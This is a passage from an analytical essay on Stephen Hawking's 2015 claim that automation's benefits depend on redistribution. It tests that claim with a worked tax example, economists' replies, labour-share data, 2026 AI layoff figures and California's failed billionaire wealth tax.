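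The word "capitalism" is also missing from the 2014 article, the Cambridge speech, the Guardian column and the book's chapter on AI. Hawking may have used it elsewhere, and he could have opposed capitalism without naming it, but these are the places where he had the most reason to use the word. Writers who call him a socialist, or a vehement critic of capitalism, are interpreting his views in a way that is debatable. He said that he wanted wealthy people to share much more, wanted profit kept out of the health service and feared the power of large corporations, but he did not propose replacing private ownership.

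Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist nicknamed the "godfather of AI", did blame capitalism by name. In a September 2025 Financial Times interview, quoted in *'Godfather of AI' says the technology will create massive unemployment* (Ma, 2025), he predicted that rich people would use AI to replace workers, with soaring profits for a small group and losses for most people. "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system," he said. The 2015 headline about Hawking fits this remark far better than it fits Hawking's answer about jobs. Yet Hinton still fears AI itself, and has long put the chance that it will wipe out humanity once it becomes superintelligent at 10% to 20%. He is also less hopeful than Hawking about sharing the proceeds. He told the newspaper that a universal basic income "won't deal with human dignity", because people get part of their sense of worth from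 having a job.

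## Whether the economic claim was right

Hawking made two claims in his answer about jobs. They need different evidence, and one could be right even if the other is wrong. The first is that if machines produce everything people need, the way people divide the output determines who is rich and who is poor. The second is that technology was already increasing inequality in 2015.

### The conditional claim, in numbers

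Imagine a country of 100 people, ten of whom own all the machines. It produces 100 units of goods a year. Wages account for 60 units, which all 100 people share equally, so everyone earns 0.6. The other 40 go to the owners, who each get 4 on top of their wages.

Automation then raises output to 1,000, and wages fall to zero. In Hawking's bad outcome, nobody redistributes anything, so each owner has 100 and the other 90 people have nothing, even though the country is ten times richer than before. If the government instead takes 30% of the owners' income and divides it equally among all 100 people, everyone gets 3, five times the old wage, and each owner ends up with 73.

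| | Each non-owner has | Each owner has | Owner's income as a multiple of a non-owner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.6 | 4.6 | about 8 |
| After, no tax | 0 | 100 | no limit |
| After, 6% tax | 0.6 | 94.6 | about 158 |
| After, 30% tax | 3 | 73 | about 24 |
| After, 60% tax | 6 | 46 | about 8 |

A 6% tax is enough to replace the lost wages, but restoring the original gap between owners and everyone else takes a 60% tax. At rates in between, non-owners are better off than ever before despite record inequality, so poverty can disappear while inequality grows. The ten owners keep their machines at every rate in the table, so a country can meet Hawking's condition with private ownership and taxes.

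The owners still have a reason to lobby. A 30% tax costs each of them 27 units, even though it leaves them with about sixteen times their old income.

The example assumes that the tax doesn't reduce output, that the owners can't move the machines abroad, and that the government can collect the tax. Economists have disputed all three assumptions, but Hawking's earliest critics challenged his premise instead.

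### The free-market reply

The Foundation for Economic Education replied to Hawking within three weeks, in *Stephen Hawking Doesn't Understand Economics* (2015). The article quoted his answer in full and argued that he had accepted the idea of technological unemployment too quickly. A machine doing one job can't do another at the same time, so even if machines were better than people at everything, it would make economic sense to leave people the work where the machines' advantage is smallest. Economists call this comparative advantage. The article added that about 45% of American workers were in farming almost 150 years ago and under 2% are now, with no shortage of food or jobs.

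This argument addresses what Hawking wrote, because it implies that his "if" could not come true. It works well against forecasts of mass unemployment, but Hawking didn't make one. Even if the argument is right and people still have work, they may not earn enough to live on. Suppose a robot bakes ten loaves an hour and costs a dollar an hour to rent. A person who bakes one loaf an hour can't earn more than ten cents an hour, because the bakery would rent the robot instead. The wage is higher if robots stay scarce and expensive.

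Barry Brownstein's 2018 article for FEE makes a better argument, using washing machines as its example. They spared women hundreds of hours of labour a year and made poor and middle-class households better off without anyone redistributing the manufacturers' wealth. Hawking's answer overlooks that competing owners pass on much of the gain as lower prices, which in an ordinary economy may matter more than any tax. But those households bought their washing machines with wages, which most people in Hawking's economy don't have, and lower prices don't help people with no income.

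Both articles also argue against things Hawking never proposed, because they respond to headlines that portrayed him as anti-capitalist. The first ends with a case against minimum wages and occupational licensing, and Brownstein warns against planned economies.

### Replies from the left

The economist David Ruccio's main point, in an October 2015 blog post, was to blame "the capitalist use of machinery". This goes beyond Hawking's text. In the worked example, the same ten people own the machines throughout, and whether the other 90 are destitute depends on the tax. In *Capitalism and technology*, Ruccio (2015) also made a small addition to Hawking's account, that the owners' lobbying succeeds "only if the rest of us are convinced" by it. This is a useful correction for a democracy, where owners have to win over voters as well as politicians.

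ALB, the contributor to the socialist forum, addressed this difficulty directly in *Stephen Hawkins*, writing that Hawking was "not quite right" to say that the outcome depends on distribution, because it depends on who owns the machines. In ALB's view, the economic laws of capitalism will decide who gets what as long as a minority owns the machines, and only common ownership would let society choose. Hawking thought sharing the wealth would be enough. ALB does not explain why a tax could not work. The obvious reason would be that the owners are powerful enough to stop it, which Hawking had already said.

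ALB also doubted that capitalism would ever reach full automation, because employers buy machines only when they are cheaper than workers. The number of automated "rollover" car washes in Britain had more than halved in fifteen years, from about 9,000 to under 4,200, while hand car washes using cheap migrant labour rose from 4,000 to at least 20,000. If robots caused mass unemployment, wages would fall and some employers would go back to hiring people. FEE would reject ALB's politics, but both argue that people will keep working because they can still undercut the machines.

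A writer can blame capitalism without calling for an end to private ownership. In an October 2015 article that Common Dreams also ran, Laurie Penny discussed a universal basic income more favourably than any other remedy. A basic income would leave the machines with their owners, and Penny wrote that it might be the only way to save capitalism from itself.

The Harvard economist Richard Freeman, who was not replying to Hawking, proposed a different solution. In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, Freeman (2015) asks readers to imagine a robot that can do their job and earn their pay. If they own it, they keep the income and gain free time, but if someone else owns it, they have to look for worse-paid work. Freeman thought governments could in principle tax the owners and share the money, but that weak unions, tight budgets and ageing populations made this harder. He wanted workers to own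 capital, above all through shares in the firms that employ them, as at the British retailer John Lewis.

In the worked example, equal ownership would give each of the 100 people 10 units without any tax, and the owners would have nobody to lobby against. So Freeman's plan removes the political fight that Hawking's outcome depends on. But people need wages to buy shares, or a job to receive shares from an employer, so they would have to acquire their stake before automation was complete.

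### Whether a tax on owners would hold

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took up much the same condition as Hawking. They start from Thomas Piketty's theory that wealth concentrates without limit unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a war interrupts the process. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. Machines needed workers to run them, so as the rich accumulated machines, each extra machine earned less and workers became more valuable. Owners' share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. Once robots can do all the work, extra machines no longer need workers, and the owners' share rises towards 100%.

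Incomes would then be roughly as unequal as ownership is now. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth. The gap would keep widening because the rich save more and can get better investments, and Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep, worldwide tax on capital could contain it.

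On Trammell and Patel's account, the owners need only prevent a tax for inequality to grow, as Hawking's answer suggests. They think such a tax would be easier to justify than today's taxes in one way, since nobody would have to be rewarded for working hard. It would also be easier to escape. If an investor with equal holdings in two countries puts all new money into the one with lower taxes, the holdings there take around a decade to reach twice those in the other country at a 5% return. At a 100% return, which Trammell and Patel consider possible in an economy of self-multiplying robots, this takes a year. The 30% tax in the worked example might therefore drive the machines out of the country unless other governments charged a similar tax.

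In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that they jumped to an extreme. He says labour's share of income can fall to zero only if people no longer have a comparative advantage at anything, or if capital keeps growing forever without its returns falling too low to attract savers. Fast progress makes the second less likely, because it makes last year's machines obsolete and investors have to recover that loss. He finds it plausible that capital owners' share could rise to 60% or 70% and stop there. People would then still earn wages, and a tax on capital would hurt them by leaving them fewer machines to work with. So a tax that would be harmless in Hawking's fully automated economy could hurt workers on the way to it.

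The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but rejects the premises. They assume that people would still control the machines and that courts would still enforce property rights, and he sees little reason to expect either once AI surpasses people at everything. If both did hold, he thinks a very small tax would keep everyone in great comfort, much as the 6% tax does in the example. Extreme inequality in itself would not trouble him, though he concedes that great wealth turns into political power. His objection raises Hawking's other fear, that nobody would be able to control AI.

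### Was technology already driving inequality?

Hawking's factual claim is well supported for wages in the United States. Daron Acemoglu (whose history of political power Brownstein had cited against Hawking) and Pascual Restrepo published the major study, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, in 2022. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and birthplace. They estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over between 1980 and 2016, based on whether its members had done routine jobs in industries that automated quickly. They then compared these estimates with the change in each group's pay. Automation accounted for 50% to 70% of the change in the wage gaps between groups, while the decline of unions and the growing market power of firms mattered much less.

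The study covers the years Hawking had in mind and supports his claim that technology was driving inequality. But it is about gaps between groups of workers, not the gap between workers and machine-owners that he discussed in his previous sentence.

Freeman points out that rich countries all have access to the same technology, yet inequality is higher in those with weak unions and welfare protections, such as the United States. Technology could widen wage gaps everywhere without explaining why they are so much wider in some countries. That leaves a large role for politics, which Hawking's last sentence omits.

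Labour's share of income, the part that goes to workers as pay and benefits, is closer to Hawking's concern with owners. In American business, it fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026), then to 52.8% in the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, had fallen to 49.6% by the third quarter (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

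Workers' share of income has moved in the direction Hawking described, but AI can't explain most of the fall. The business measure was already mostly between 54% and 57% from 2010 onwards. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports economist Gregory Daco's view that even the recent productivity gains predate AI. *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (International Business Times, 2026) notes that economists also disagree about how much of the long decline comes from automation, from workers' weaker bargaining power and from changes in how businesses record income.

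### AI and jobs in 2026

Machines are nowhere near producing everything. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. That is weak, but nothing like mass unemployment. The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman also used a model to estimate the net effect, which was a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in June, still very small in a country with well over 150 million jobs.

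The monthly figures didn't climb steadily either. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 and for only 1,265 in October. Meanwhile, construction employment connected with data centres was 319,000 jobs above its usual trend, although those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

Some workers have clearly lost out. Goldman sees weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Faisal (2026) reports in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that a Stanford study of August 2026 found employment about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Larger losses may follow, though most people would still have work under Goldman's forecast. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman expects AI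 to displace one worker in eleven, and that companies have tended to save such layoffs for recessions.

In November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, described two possible outcomes that resemble Hawking's. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he said AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity, with gains widely shared", or the gains could go to the owners of a few winning companies. He thought much would depend on whether AI companies kept competing. Hawking had said the outcome depended on redistribution. Barr's focus on competition, which lowers prices, is closer to Brownstein's example of washing machines.

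### Owners against a wealth tax

Hawking's remark about lobbying had a fairly direct test in California in November 2026. Proposition 40 would have charged residents worth more than $1 billion a one-time tax of 5% of their wealth, with about 90% of the money going to health care and the rest to education and food assistance. Opponents, many of them technology executives and investors, spent $378.4 million against it and on related measures, while supporters raised $33.5 million (Hong, 2026, *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*). Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave about $102 million. Voters rejected the tax by 52.8% to 47.2%.

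The union behind the proposed wealth tax expected it to raise $100 billion, according to Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*. If that estimate was right, the $378 million that opponents spent was less than 0.4% of what the tax would have cost the state's billionaires, so even a campaign with a modest chance of success would have been a good investment.

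Spending may not have decided the vote. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed the tax, as did Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association. They feared that rich residents, whose income tax the state budget relies on heavily, would leave. Brin and his co-founder Larry Page had already begun cutting ties with California. Newsom said he would support a national tax instead, which fits Trammell and Patel's point about owners who can move. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) cites a voter poll in which about seven in ten people aged 65 or over said they had voted no, as did nearly six in ten with household incomes of $100,000 or more. The margin was under six points, so the spending could have made the difference, but nobody can tell from the result whether it did.

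The billionaires also put a countermeasure, Proposition 42, on the same ballot to prohibit new state taxes on personal property, including wealth, as Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) reported in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*. Proposition 42 was ahead by 2.6 points with an estimated 96% of votes counted when the Associated Press said it was set to pass, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). The union plans to propose its tax again in 2028 if the legislature does not find another way to fund health care, but it will now have to overcome the ban.
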